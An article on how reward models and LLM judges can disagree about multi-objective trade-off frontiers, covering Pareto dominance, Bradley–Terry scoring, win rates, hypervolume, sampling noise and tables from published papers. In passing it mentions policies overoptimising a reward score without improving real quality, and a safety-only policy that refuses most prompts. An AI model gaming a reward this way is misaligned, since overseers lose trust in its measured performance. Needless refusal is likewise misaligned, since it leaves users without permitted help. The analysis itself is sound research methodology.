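# Disagreement between reward models and LLM judges about where trade-off frontiers lie

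## How a trade-off frontier is drawn and who does the scoring

Developers usually want a language model to have several qualities, some of which conflict. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that has to answer accurately, refuse dangerous requests, admit uncertainty and be brief. A chatbot that refuses anything remotely risky will be safe but not very useful. Multi-objective alignment is the branch of machine-learning research on training models for conflicting aims like these. Researchers compare methods by their trade-off frontiers, curves that show how much of one quality a model must give up to gain more of another.

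Drawing such a curve requires scoring the model's answers, and in practice this is mostly done by other models. Reward models, which learn from human choices between answers, produce most of the scores. LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to grade or compare answers, produce much of the rest, and people provide a small share. When a reward model and a judge score the same answers, the resulting curves may differ.

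### Points, dominance and the frontier

An objective is one quality on which answers receive scores, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A policy is a language model, or one setting of it, whose answers an evaluator scores. Suppose four policies answer the same test prompts and one evaluator gives them these average scores out of ten (the numbers are invented):

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Total at weights 0.8 / 0.2 |
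|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

B beats D on both objectives, so nobody who trusts this evaluator has a reason to choose D. This is called Pareto dominance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) defines policy π as dominating π′ when J(m, π) ≥ J(m, π′) for every objective m and the inequality is strict for at least one, where J(m, π) is the average score of π on m. None of A, B and C dominates another, so those three make up the frontier.

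A policy is Pareto-optimal only if no possible policy dominates it, and nobody can train every possible policy. Papers instead plot what Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, call an "empirical front", the points obtained by trying each weighting in a list. This front depends on which policies were trained and on the evaluator.

Hypervolume squeezes a frontier into one number. Pick a reference point worse than everything on the plot, here (0, 0), draw the rectangle from it to each frontier point, and take the area the rectangles cover together. For A, B and C that area is 48. Take B away and it drops to 39; add D and it stays at 48. (Move the reference point and the figures change.)

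The last two columns of the table use preference weights, which sum to one and set how much each objective counts. A policy's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight, and the policy with the highest total is the best one for a user with those weights. Some frontier points are not selected under any weights. If B had scored 5.2 on both objectives, neither A nor C would dominate it, but one of them would always have a higher total, of at least 5.5. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) lists this among the drawbacks of training on a fixed weighted sum, which cannot reach balanced solutions where the frontier curves inward.

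### From weights to a plotted curve

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, followed what is now the usual pipeline. They took eleven weightings of two objectives, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. At each weighting, the policy answered a set of validation prompts, and one reward model per objective scored every answer. Averaging the scores gives one point per weighting, or eleven points on the plot for each method. Lee and colleagues use the same eleven weightings for two objectives and thirteen for three. Others use fewer. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, use six, and Li and colleagues use four. With so few points, much of the curve is interpolated.

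Methods differ mostly in how they get a policy for each weighting. Weighted-sum reinforcement learning trains a separate policy per weighting, rewarding it with the weighted total of the reward models' scores and penalising it for drifting far from the starting model. Merged-expert methods such as Rewarded Soups train one specialist per objective, then average the specialists' parameters in proportion to the weights. A related approach instead mixes the specialists' next-word probabilities. Prompt-conditioned methods train a single model that reads the weights in its prompt. On one task, Lee and colleagues measured about 102 GPU hours for eleven weighted-sum runs, 18.5 for Rewarded Soups and 9 for MAESTRO, their own prompt-conditioned method.

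MAESTRO's prompts begin with a line like "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Lee and colleagues show how the weights change the answer to one question, about which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, elk and bear. At equal weights it gives a similar list and adds a reminder about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness it refuses to answer. The evaluator's scores determine whether the equal-weight answer counts as safer than the first, and by how much, and therefore where its point falls on the plot.

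### What a reward model's score means

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons whose original use, as Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out, was matching players in games. Each answer has a hidden strength p, and the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b is p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rewrites strength as p = e^r, where the score r can be any number, positive or negative. The formula then becomes

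P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Training a reward model starts with a person picking one of two answers to the same prompt. A neural network scores both answers, and the formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability for the person's choice. Training adjusts the network to raise that probability, with a loss of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) for each pair. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so most of the adjustment comes from pairs the network ranks wrongly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

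The reward model's loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged, so a raw score of 1.9 has no meaning by itself. The offset cancels when two policies answer the same prompts, because it raises both averages equally. This is one good reason to keep the prompt set fixed. Sun and Shen argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, whatever the spacing between their scores. The right order is enough for choosing between two answers, but a frontier plots average scores, which also depend on the spacing.

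*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three further assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, and it doesn't matter which annotator made the comparison. Real data often violate these assumptions. The single-number assumption is the least plausible when people judge answers as a whole, which is one reason to fit a separate reward model to each objective.

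Some scorers in the pipeline were not trained on preferences. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the humour score comes from a classifier that separates funny text from unfunny text, and the faithfulness score from a detector of unsupported claims in summaries. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from two reward models built on GPT-2 large, a small model by current standards, and trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. Tan and colleagues use the same two reward models. Lee and colleagues write that each objective "is defined operationally by the reward model that scores it", so the harmlessness axis on such a plot shows only the harmlessness model's score.

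### Three ways to use an LLM judge

A judge needs no fitting. It needs an instruction, and researchers write three rather different ones.

Some studies ask an LLM judge for component scores, each grading an answer on a single objective. For each of 500 test prompts, Tan and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 the prompt, an answer and a description of one criterion, and had it return a whole number from 0 to 10. These scores can directly replace a reward model's in the pipeline, which gives a frontier with the same axes.

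Others use component comparisons, which ask which of two answers is better on a single objective. Gupta and colleagues added such a test because their plotted frontiers used the same reward models that the policies had trained on, and a policy can learn to raise a score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure (overoptimisation). They had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 of their policy's answers with those of rival methods, and accepted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped. To win on a prompt, a method had to be better on one objective and at least tie on the other. This test applies Pareto dominance to each prompt and produces a win rate, the share of comparisons a policy wins against a named opponent, but it does not directly produce a frontier.

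Component comparisons can also score each component on different prompts, and part of a trade-off may appear only when the same answers are scored on both. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each policy with the starting model, judging helpfulness on 129 innocuous prompts and harmlessness on 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The two sets do not overlap, so refusing a dangerous request does not lower a policy's helpfulness score. In their reward-model evaluation on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, every answer received both scores. There the policy trained for safety alone refused most prompts and scored 13.05 for harmlessness and −7.21 for helpfulness.

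The remaining use is the overall verdict, a single choice of the better answer with all objectives considered. Vári-Kakas and colleagues collected these verdicts from GPT-4o alongside component comparisons. They always compared against a "golden" answer, the one with the highest total rating across four objectives in the UltraFeedback dataset, and they report net win rates (wins minus losses, in percent). An overall verdict combines the objectives using unstated weights, so it can show which policy is preferable but not where that policy belongs on the plot.

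### Four things evaluators can disagree about

A frontier supports several separate conclusions, and two evaluators may agree on some but not others, so saying only that they disagree is too vague to be very useful.

Two evaluators can disagree about which policies are on the frontier. Suppose a second evaluator agrees with the table about A, B and C but gives D 6.5 on both objectives. D now dominates B, and the frontier runs through A, D and C. Something similar happens in Tan and colleagues' results for their 8-billion-parameter models, which include SOLO-R0, a policy trained on only one objective. (Its label suggests the helpfulness specialist, though its scores look like those of a harmlessness specialist.) Under the reward models, SOLO-R0 has the highest harmlessness score of the six policies, 1.12, so nothing dominates it. Under the DeepSeek judge, it scores 3.57 for helpfulness and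 8.71 for harmlessness, and is dominated by PLC, the paper's own method, which scores 5.71 and 9.28. These margins are too wide to be explained by sampling noise on 500 prompts. The other single-objective policy, SOLO-R1, is off the frontier under the reward models and on it under the judge, but its lead over PLC in helpfulness is only 0.08, which is probably not meaningful.

Most papers compare methods less by single points than by how far out their frontiers lie. If one frontier encloses another, the outer one is better; if they cross, the comparison depends on a summary measure such as hypervolume. Lee and colleagues rescored existing answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the frontier of Rewards-in-Context, a method that writes target reward values into the prompt, fell well inside those of the methods that use reinforcement learning. A change of scorer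 can therefore leave the best method unchanged while shifting the other frontiers relative to one another. It can also make very little difference. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), GPT-4o and a Qwen-based judge rated how engaging a set of mathematics solutions was, and they ranked the methods identically.

Evaluators can also disagree about the exchange rate between objectives. Moving from B to A in the table gains 2 points of helpfulness and loses 3 of harmlessness. If an evaluator scored A's harmlessness at 5, A, B and C would all stay on the frontier, but the loss would be only 1 point. Tan and colleagues' two single-objective policies show a real case. Under the reward models, going from SOLO-R1 to SOLO-R0 loses 2.26 points of helpfulness and gains 2.35 of harmlessness, close to one for one. Under the judge, the same move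 loses 2.22 and gains 0.24. The two evaluators use different units, so these ratios should not be compared literally. Still, a developer would see a real choice between the policies in the reward models' plot, but hardly any reason to pick SOLO-R0 in the judge's.

How much two objectives conflict depends on their scorers as well as on the policies. Lee and colleagues took answers from a model optimised for neither objective and measured how often the two reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order. The harmlessness and helpfulness reward models agreed on 26% of pairs from HH-RLHF, far below the 50% expected by chance, so a gain on one objective usually means a loss on the other. For summary quality and faithfulness on Reddit posts, agreement was 43.6%, and they found little trade-off. When they trained with a different summary scorer, MAESTRO's frontier shrank to a single point.

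**Best point overall.** Two evaluators could agree on every number in the table and still recommend different policies, since B wins at equal weights and A wins at 0.8 to 0.2. A single judge's overall verdicts can also disagree with the average of its scores on separate criteria. On the smaller of the two models that Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested, the method MGDA-Normalised had better net win rates than MGDA-Decoupled on honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, and a worse one on instruction following. A plain average of the four would put MGDA-Normalised slightly ahead, but GPT-4o's overall verdicts favoured MGDA-Decoupled, which improved on the starting model by 4.7 points against 4.1. The gaps are small, and the researchers tested significance only against the starting model, so the reversal may be noise. It may also mean that GPT-4o gives instruction following more than a quarter of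 the weight when it judges an answer as a whole.

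## How scale, baseline and sampling noise change a frontier

Two evaluators can agree about every answer and still produce different frontiers. Reward-model plots usually show average scores, while judge results are often reported as win rates, and these two measures summarize the same preferences differently. Small test sets add noise, and the two evaluators may not even score the same prompts. Any of these can make the frontiers differ when neither evaluator is biased.

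### Average scores and win rates

Suppose two policies and a baseline are equally harmless and differ only in helpfulness. Policy A's answers score 0 or 10 with equal chance, policy B's always score 4, and the baseline's always score 3. A averages 5 and B averages 4, so A dominates B on a plot of average scores. If a judge's preferences match these scores, B wins 100% of its comparisons with the baseline and A wins 50%, so B dominates A on a plot of win rates.

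The average reflects the size of A's wins, while the win rate only counts them. The result also depends on the baseline. Against one that always scored 5, B would lose every comparison and A would still win half, so the judge's plot would agree with the reward model's.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives an example that is more worrying for harmlessness. One option always scores 0, and the other scores 1 nine times in ten and −20 the tenth time. The second option wins 90% of comparisons but averages −1.1. A policy that is slightly safer on most prompts and disastrous on a few would likewise look excellent by win rate. The average reflects the disasters, but only if a response the reward model scores at −20 is twenty times as bad as a response scored at 1 is good, and training on pairs does not directly check this.

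Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that under the Bradley–Terry formula an average score is the average log-odds of winning, shifted by a constant. Against the baseline of 3, A's answers have log-odds of −3 and 7, which average 2, and B's have log-odds of 1. Converted to probabilities, A's answers win 5% and 99.9% of the time, or 52% on average, and B's win 73%. So even when the judge's choices are probabilistic, A has the higher average score but B wins more often. This happens because increasing an already large lead barely changes the probability of winning. A lead of 4 already wins 98% of comparisons, and raising it to 7 adds less than 2 percentage points.

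*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines an answer's win rate as its quantile among the baseline's scores on the same prompt. An answer that scores higher than everything the baseline writes therefore gets 100%, no matter how large the margin is.

Zhang and Ranganath argue for win rates by proving that the only evaluation that respects both the preferences and how often each answer occurs is a win rate, or an average of some increasing function of the preference probability. An average score qualifies only where the Bradley–Terry formula holds, which is a reason not to trust average scores on data that may not fit it. But the theorem doesn't determine which function to use, and it gives no reason to prefer the plain win rate where the formula holds.

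They also prove that, under the formula, all these versions have the same best policy, one that does as well as possible against every opponent. That is reassuring for training on a single objective but helps much less with a frontier, because policies in the middle give up some helpfulness by design and the theorem covers only the best policy. A stricter condition guarantees agreement. If one policy's scores are at least as high as another's at every percentile on every prompt, it cannot rank lower on either summary, whatever the baseline. A's mixture of 0s and 10s fails this condition against B's steady 4.

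Real preferences may not fit any set of scores. If people prefer X to Y 60% of the time and Y to Z 70% of the time, the formula requires them to prefer X to Z 77.8% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that, in general, exact scores exist only if the log-odds around every cycle of comparisons sum to zero. LLM judges can violate this condition badly, preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that such cycles make rankings highly sensitive to the choice of baseline.

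Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the baseline matters. They ranked 22 models on 750 prompts with each of five judges, using each model in turn as the baseline. They compared the rankings with a human one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Switching from the best baseline to the worst lowered the correlation by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while switching from the best judge to the worst lowered it by 0.18 when every pair of models was compared directly. The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts did not help rank the others.

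In the judge results described earlier, Li and colleagues compared every policy with the starting model. This is a good way to test whether training helped, but it is less suitable for ranking the trained policies against one another, since most of them may beat the starting model on the same prompts. Vári-Kakas and colleagues' "golden" answers carry the opposite risk, because they may be too good for a small model to beat.

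### Which changes of scale matter

Rescaling one objective's scores can reverse some conclusions without affecting others. In the table below, all policies answer the same prompts, and the higher-scoring answer wins each comparison.

| Change to one objective's scores | Dominance between averages | Best policy at fixed weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one constant to every score | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
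| Add a different constant for each prompt | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Multiply every score by one positive number | Unchanged | Can change | Unchanged |
| Multiply by a different positive number for each prompt | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |
| Bend the scale with an increasing curve | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |

The second row covers the per-prompt constant that preference training leaves undetermined, which can still cause problems when researchers combine several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that the median or minimum of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has a different constant for the same prompt. The paper's remedy is a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

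The invented policies A (8, 3), B (6, 6) and C (3, 8) from the opening table illustrate the third row. Doubling every harmlessness score leaves all three on the frontier, but at equal weights their totals become 7, 9 and 9.5, so C replaces B as the best policy. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore define a trade-off only relative to the units of two particular scorers, and the same weights define a different trade-off with a judge's 0-to-10 grades.

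Taking square roots illustrates the last row. In the first example in this section, A's scores become 0 and 3.16, which average 1.58, and B's become 2, so B now dominates. The order within each pair of answers is unchanged, and Yu proves that, for noiseless comparisons, no increasing rescaling can change the win rates. Using win rates doesn't require deciding how far apart scores should be, but the results depend on the opponent.

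### Hypervolume and its reference point

Two evaluators can give identical scores and still rank two methods differently if the methods are compared by hypervolume with different reference points. Suppose method P produces policies at (4, 1) and (1, 4), and method Q produces one at (3, 3). None of the three policies dominates another. Measured from (0, 0), Q covers 3 × 3 = 9 and P covers 4 + 4 − 1 = 7, after subtracting the overlap. Measured from (−5, −5), Q covers 8 × 8 = 64 and P covers 54 + 54 − 36 = 72. The methods tie at 16 when the reference point is (−1, −1), and moving it further down that diagonal favours P.

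This happens because P has the higher maximum on each axis, 4 against 3, and a distant reference point adds long strips of area under those maxima. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes the general effect, in which a distant reference point favours extreme points and a close one gives more weight to less extreme points.

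A reward model's scale has no obvious worst score, unlike a judge's 0-to-10 scale, so researchers have to choose a reference point for measuring hypervolume. Lee and colleagues take the lowest score that any compared method gets on each objective and subtract a tenth of the range. This sensibly keeps every point inside the plot, but it makes the comparison between two methods depend on a third. Applied to P and Q alone, the rule gives a reference point of (0.7, 0.7), and Q has the larger hypervolume, 5.3 to 1.9. Adding a much worse method with one policy at (−5, −5) moves the reference point to (−5.9, −5.9), and P then has the larger hypervolume, 89 to 79.

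Other summary numbers don't need a reference point but depend on assumptions of their own. Lee and colleagues also report an "inner product", which is the weighted total score of the policy trained or prompted for each weighting, averaged over all the weightings. On their summarisation task, hypervolume and inner product rank the five methods very differently. Panacea, which builds the weights into a model's parameters, has the lowest hypervolume, 0.79, and the highest inner product, 0.67. MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume, 1.48, but comes third on inner product with 0.60. Both rankings come from the same pair of scorers, so a reader who saw hypervolume from one evaluator and inner product from another could easily mistake a difference between measures for a disagreement between evaluators.

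### Margins of error

A win rate measured on a sample of prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of prompts, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a win rate near 50%, the margin is ±10.8 percentage points on the 83 prompts that Li and colleagues used for harmlessness and ±8.6 on their 129 helpfulness prompts. On the 1,000 comparisons in Gupta and colleagues' test, it would be ±3.1. When Li and colleagues' two win rates are plotted against each other, each point therefore has a range of about 17 percentage points for helpfulness and 22 for harmlessness.

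When two policies are tested on separate samples of prompts, the errors in both win rates contribute to the error in the gap between them. With 83 prompts in each sample, the margin of error on that gap is about 15 points. Testing both policies on the same prompts usually reduces this margin, because subtracting one result from the other on each prompt cancels whatever makes the prompt easy or hard for both. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends paired comparisons for this reason.

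The textbook formula also gives intervals that are too narrow for small samples. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025), nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when the observed win rate is 0% or 100%. For example, it gives a policy that wins all 83 harmlessness comparisons a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, puts that policy's true win rate between about 96% and 100%.

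When two models are each compared with a common baseline, ties make differences harder to detect, because only prompts on which the models' verdicts differ help to rank them. With o3 as the baseline, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the verdicts were the same on 55% of prompts. They calculated that, at this rate, a one-sided 5% test would need 83 prompts in total for an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one model won 70% of the informative prompts, and 1,372 if it won 55%. Differences of a few points between neighbouring policies on a frontier are much too small to detect reliably with sets of this size.

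Repeated runs help show whether a reported lead could be due to chance. On harmlessness and helpfulness in the BeaverTails dataset, MAESTRO's hypervolume over five random seeds was 10.59 (standard deviation 0.22), against 9.48 (0.11) for Bone Soups, a method that merges specialist models. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On summarisation the two methods were effectively tied, with MAESTRO at 1.478 (0.111) and Bone Soups at 1.470 (0.026).

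None of these margins covers a judge's systematic errors. More prompts narrow the interval around the value the judge tends towards, even if that value is wrong. Arawjo found that tests run directly on judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of judge-human agreement, the risk of false positives was greatest when agreement was almost perfect.

### Why noisy frontiers lie too far out

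Noise can easily change which policies appear to dominate others. If two identical policies are measured on two objectives with independent, continuous errors, there is a 50% chance that one will appear better on both and so seem to dominate the other. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) therefore treats dominance between noisy points as a probability and evaluates points repeatedly to estimate their averages better.

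Sampling errors push a measured frontier outward when researchers keep only the outermost points. If eleven policies all have a true win rate of 50% and each is measured on its own sample of 83 prompts, the best measured win rate will average about 59%. With four policies it will average about 56%, so a method plotted at eleven weightings gains more from luck than one plotted at four. The effect is smaller when the policies share prompts, because their errors then move together. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that it is strongest when the winner has many close competitors. Neighbouring weightings on a frontier are often close competitors.

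Klikovits and Arcaini (2021), in *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimisation*, show the effect by running an evolutionary search for 100 rounds on a test problem whose true frontier is known, with random noise added to every measurement. The reported frontier lay well beyond the true one, at scores that no solution could achieve on average. When they measured the selected solutions without the noise, the points fell back to near the true frontier, and some turned out to be dominated by others. The average fall was larger than the standard deviation of the noise. An evolutionary search repeatedly selects solutions with lucky measurements, so the effect should be much smaller for eleven trained policies, although choosing checkpoints and training settings on the test prompts would add further rounds of selection. Lee and colleagues avoided this when tuning two rival methods by choosing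 the settings on prompts kept out of the final evaluation.

Noise in the scores can make a frontier look better on standard measures. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, took a fixed set of solutions and added increasing amounts of error to their scores. One common measure, R2, is calculated by simulating many users with different weights, letting each pick the solution that looks best, and averaging the totals they appear to get. Lower is better in this example. As the error grew from 0.01 to 0.2, R2 improved from 12.7 to 7.1, but the users' choices became slightly worse, with their true totals rising from 13.0 to 13.4.

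A frontier leaves out points that score badly by chance, so sampling noise can make evaluators disagree even when their preferences are the same. An evaluator with noisier scores or fewer prompts will tend to draw the frontier further beyond the true one, and a method with more points to choose from will benefit more. Averages over every weighting, such as Lee and colleagues' inner product, largely avoid this problem because they keep the unlucky points.

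Most methods for estimating uncertainty across a whole frontier come from outside multi-objective alignment. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), a study of when reasoning models should stop thinking, uses the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random to estimate how much a result varies. Each of 10,000 rounds redraws the questions, using the same draw for all six models, then redraws the recorded attempts at each question and recomputes the frontier. The resulting bands show how much the curve depends on the sample. They do not remove the outward bias, because every round again selects points that scored well partly by chance. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow on small test sets.

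Economists have gone further for the frontier between fairness and accuracy in prediction algorithms. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) derives how an estimated frontier varies from sample to sample and estimates how far an algorithm lies from the frontier's fairest point. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) adds a confidence set for the frontier when outcomes are known only for some people. The 2024 results extend to other frontiers that form part of the boundary of a convex set, which never curves inward. Frontiers of language models can curve inward, so the method would need adapting for them.

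### Different prompts for different scores

Even a perfect evaluator gives different frontiers on different prompts. Suppose policy X scores 8 for helpfulness on innocuous prompts and 1 on dangerous ones, which it refuses. Policy Y scores 7 on innocuous prompts and 5 on dangerous ones, where it offers safe partial help. If a tenth of the test prompts are dangerous, X leads 7.3 to 6.8 on average. If half are, Y leads 6.0 to 4.5. Y overtakes X once dangerous prompts exceed a fifth of the set. A reward model that scored the half-dangerous set and a judge that scored everyday requests would therefore rank X and Y differently, even if both would give every answer the same score.

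Scoring the two axes on separate prompts is an extreme version of this. In a test like Li and colleagues' with GPT-4o, X would lead 8 to 7 on helpfulness despite its refusals. The resulting plot is a reasonable way to show whether a policy can tell the two kinds of request apart. It cannot show how much helpfulness the person asking loses when an answer is made safer, which is what most readers take a trade-off frontier to mean.

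When policies plotted on the same axis answer different prompts, the undetermined per-prompt constants in reward-model scores no longer cancel. If a reward model scores every answer to cooking questions 2 points higher than answers to legal ones, a policy tested on more cooking questions gets a higher average score even if its answers are no better.

The choice of prompts can hide or create a difference between methods. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) compares training methods that guard against bad outcomes with similar methods that do not. On randomly chosen prompts, the two groups were largely indistinguishable. On the 100 most severe unsafe prompts, the cautious methods kept higher win rates, while the others lost badly on more prompts. Lee and colleagues found that MAESTRO's lead also varied and was widest on BeaverTails. They attribute this to that dataset's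 longer prompts, which compete with the stated weights for influence over the answer.

Comparing a judge's results on one set of prompts with a reward model's on another is risky, because evaluators do well on different prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how often evaluators chose a correct answer over an incorrect one. Claude 3.5, prompted as a judge, was right on 86% of mathematics pairs, and Athene-RM-70B, a reward model, was right on 79%. On programming pairs, the judge was right on 54% and the reward model on 68%. Their averages over five kinds of task differed by one percentage point.

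## Studies that score the same models with both evaluators

Researchers have rarely set out to compare reward models with LLM judges on a trade-off frontier. Most of the evidence comes from papers that propose a training method, plot its results using reward models, and add an LLM judge as a second check. The authors seldom discuss where the two evaluators disagree, so readers mostly have to work it out from the tables. When Lee and colleagues rescored MAESTRO's answers, they used different reward models and no LLM judge.

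Four papers give enough detail to compare reward models' and LLM judges' scores for the same models. Tan and colleagues propose Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), which lets training temporarily lower one objective if the others gain enough. Li and colleagues propose GAPO, which searches for training steps that improve every objective at once. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents HoE, which combines small add-on modules, each specialised in one objective or one mixture of objectives.

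### How much of the frontier the judges scored

None of the four papers plots the same frontier with both the judge and the reward models. Tan and colleagues used reward models to score policies at six weightings, but used the DeepSeek judge to score each method only at equal weights. Li and colleagues plotted a frontier for a version of GAPO that accepts user weights, scoring it only with the reward models it was trained on. They used GPT-4o to judge a different group of models, which included the single-objective specialists and the versions of GAPO that take no weights.

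Chen and colleagues came closest to a full comparison. They rated five weightings with reward models and three of those with GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 gave only overall verdicts. Li, Du and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then averaged the three win rates into one number per method.

A judge that scores each method at one setting can show which method does better there, but not whether two methods' frontiers cross or how their hypervolumes compare. Evidence is therefore scarcest for disagreement about how far out the frontiers lie, which is the main concern of most of these papers.

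### Agreement about the winner

At equal weights, Tan and colleagues' reward model and LLM judge both rank PLC first at the 8-billion and 1-billion-parameter sizes. On helpfulness, they also put 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six policies in the same order at each size.

Both evaluators rank PLC first among the larger models, but they disagree about second place. Averaging the two reward-model scores puts GAPO second, with 0.70 to PLC's 1.06, and SOLO-R1 fifth, with 0.34. The judge's averages put SOLO-R1 second, with 7.13 to PLC's 7.49. (The reward averages are recalculated from the individual scores because the averages printed in the paper do not match those scores for four of the six policies.) The likely reason for the disagreement is that the judge's helpfulness scores range over 2.2 points and its harmlessness scores over less than one, so helpfulness mostly determines the judge's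 ranking even though the two nominally count equally. The reward models' two ranges are about the same size.

Li, Du and colleagues report that GPT-4's win rates "align closely" with their reward-model scores on two datasets that none of the methods had trained on. The win rates appear only in a chart, without any measure of agreement. HoE had the highest reward-model scores in 11 of 14 settings, but the same reward models guided part of its training. The paper calls the three losses slight, which is true of two of them. In the third, with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally on HelpSteer2, HoE scored 0.66, compared with 0.95 for the best of the five rivals that beat it and 0.63 for the untrained base model.

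So HoE's reward-model scores were weakest where two conflicting objectives have to be balanced. GPT-4's judgments may have shown the same weakness, but averaging the win rates would hide it. A method that wins 90% of comparisons on humour and 50% on each of the other two qualities averages 63%, the same as one that wins 63% on all three. The agreement that Li, Du and colleagues describe is about which methods are good overall and has little bearing on the shape of the trade-off.

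Another reason for caution is that in each of these papers, both evaluators favour the paper's own method. Researchers choose which judge to use, how to instruct it and whether to report its results, so they can easily leave out unfavourable results. Published papers therefore probably overstate how often the evaluators agree on the best method. Rankings of the rival methods are better evidence, because researchers have less at stake in them.

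### Disagreement about harmlessness

Among these studies, the two evaluators disagree most clearly in Tan and colleagues' harmlessness scores. The table gives both evaluators' average scores, with each policy's rank in brackets.

| Policy | Reward model, 8B | Judge, 8B | Reward model, 1B | Judge, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLO-R0 | 1.12 (1) | 8.71 (3) | 0.54 (1) | 8.63 (4) |
| PLC | 0.18 (2) | 9.28 (1) | 0.09 (2) | 9.29 (1) |
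| Rewarded Soups | −0.09 (3) | 8.33 (6) | 0.08 (3) | 8.25 (5) |
| Rewards-in-Context | −0.10 (4) | 8.56 (4) | −0.17 (4) | 8.68 (3) |
| GAPO | −0.33 (5) | 8.87 (2) | −0.18 (5) | 8.83 (2) |
| SOLO-R1 | −1.23 (6) | 8.47 (5) | −0.89 (6) | 8.10 (6) |

At each size, the two evaluators put only 9 of the 15 pairs in the same order, when chance would give 7 or 8. Some of the reversals involve gaps too small to mean much. The reversal between GAPO and Rewarded Soups, neither of which is the paper's own method, is harder to attribute to noise. At both sizes, the reward model rates Rewarded Soups as more harmless than GAPO, while the judge rates GAPO as more harmless. All four gaps are more than two and a half times their standard error, even if the reward model scored no more than the 500 prompts the judge did.

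The evaluators also disagree about which of the smaller models are on the frontier, as they did for the larger ones. SOLO-R0, which behaves like a harmlessness specialist, is again on the reward models' frontier but not the judge's. The judge's frontier contains only PLC, which beats every other policy on both objectives. As before, the judge shows a smaller gain in harmlessness for each point of helpfulness lost. Going from SOLO-R1 to SOLO-R0 loses 1.39 points of helpfulness and gains 1.43 of harmlessness under the reward models, but loses 2.14 and gains 0.53 under the judge.

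The judge's instructions partly explain the disagreement. Tan and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to balance safety with helpfulness when it scored harmlessness. Answers that are safe but preachy, or that refuse a harmless request, belong in the 6-to-8 band. The top band is for answers that refuse harmful requests without lecturing, or that offer a safe alternative in borderline cases. The harmlessness reward model had no such instructions, and its training objective doesn't specifically penalize needless refusals.

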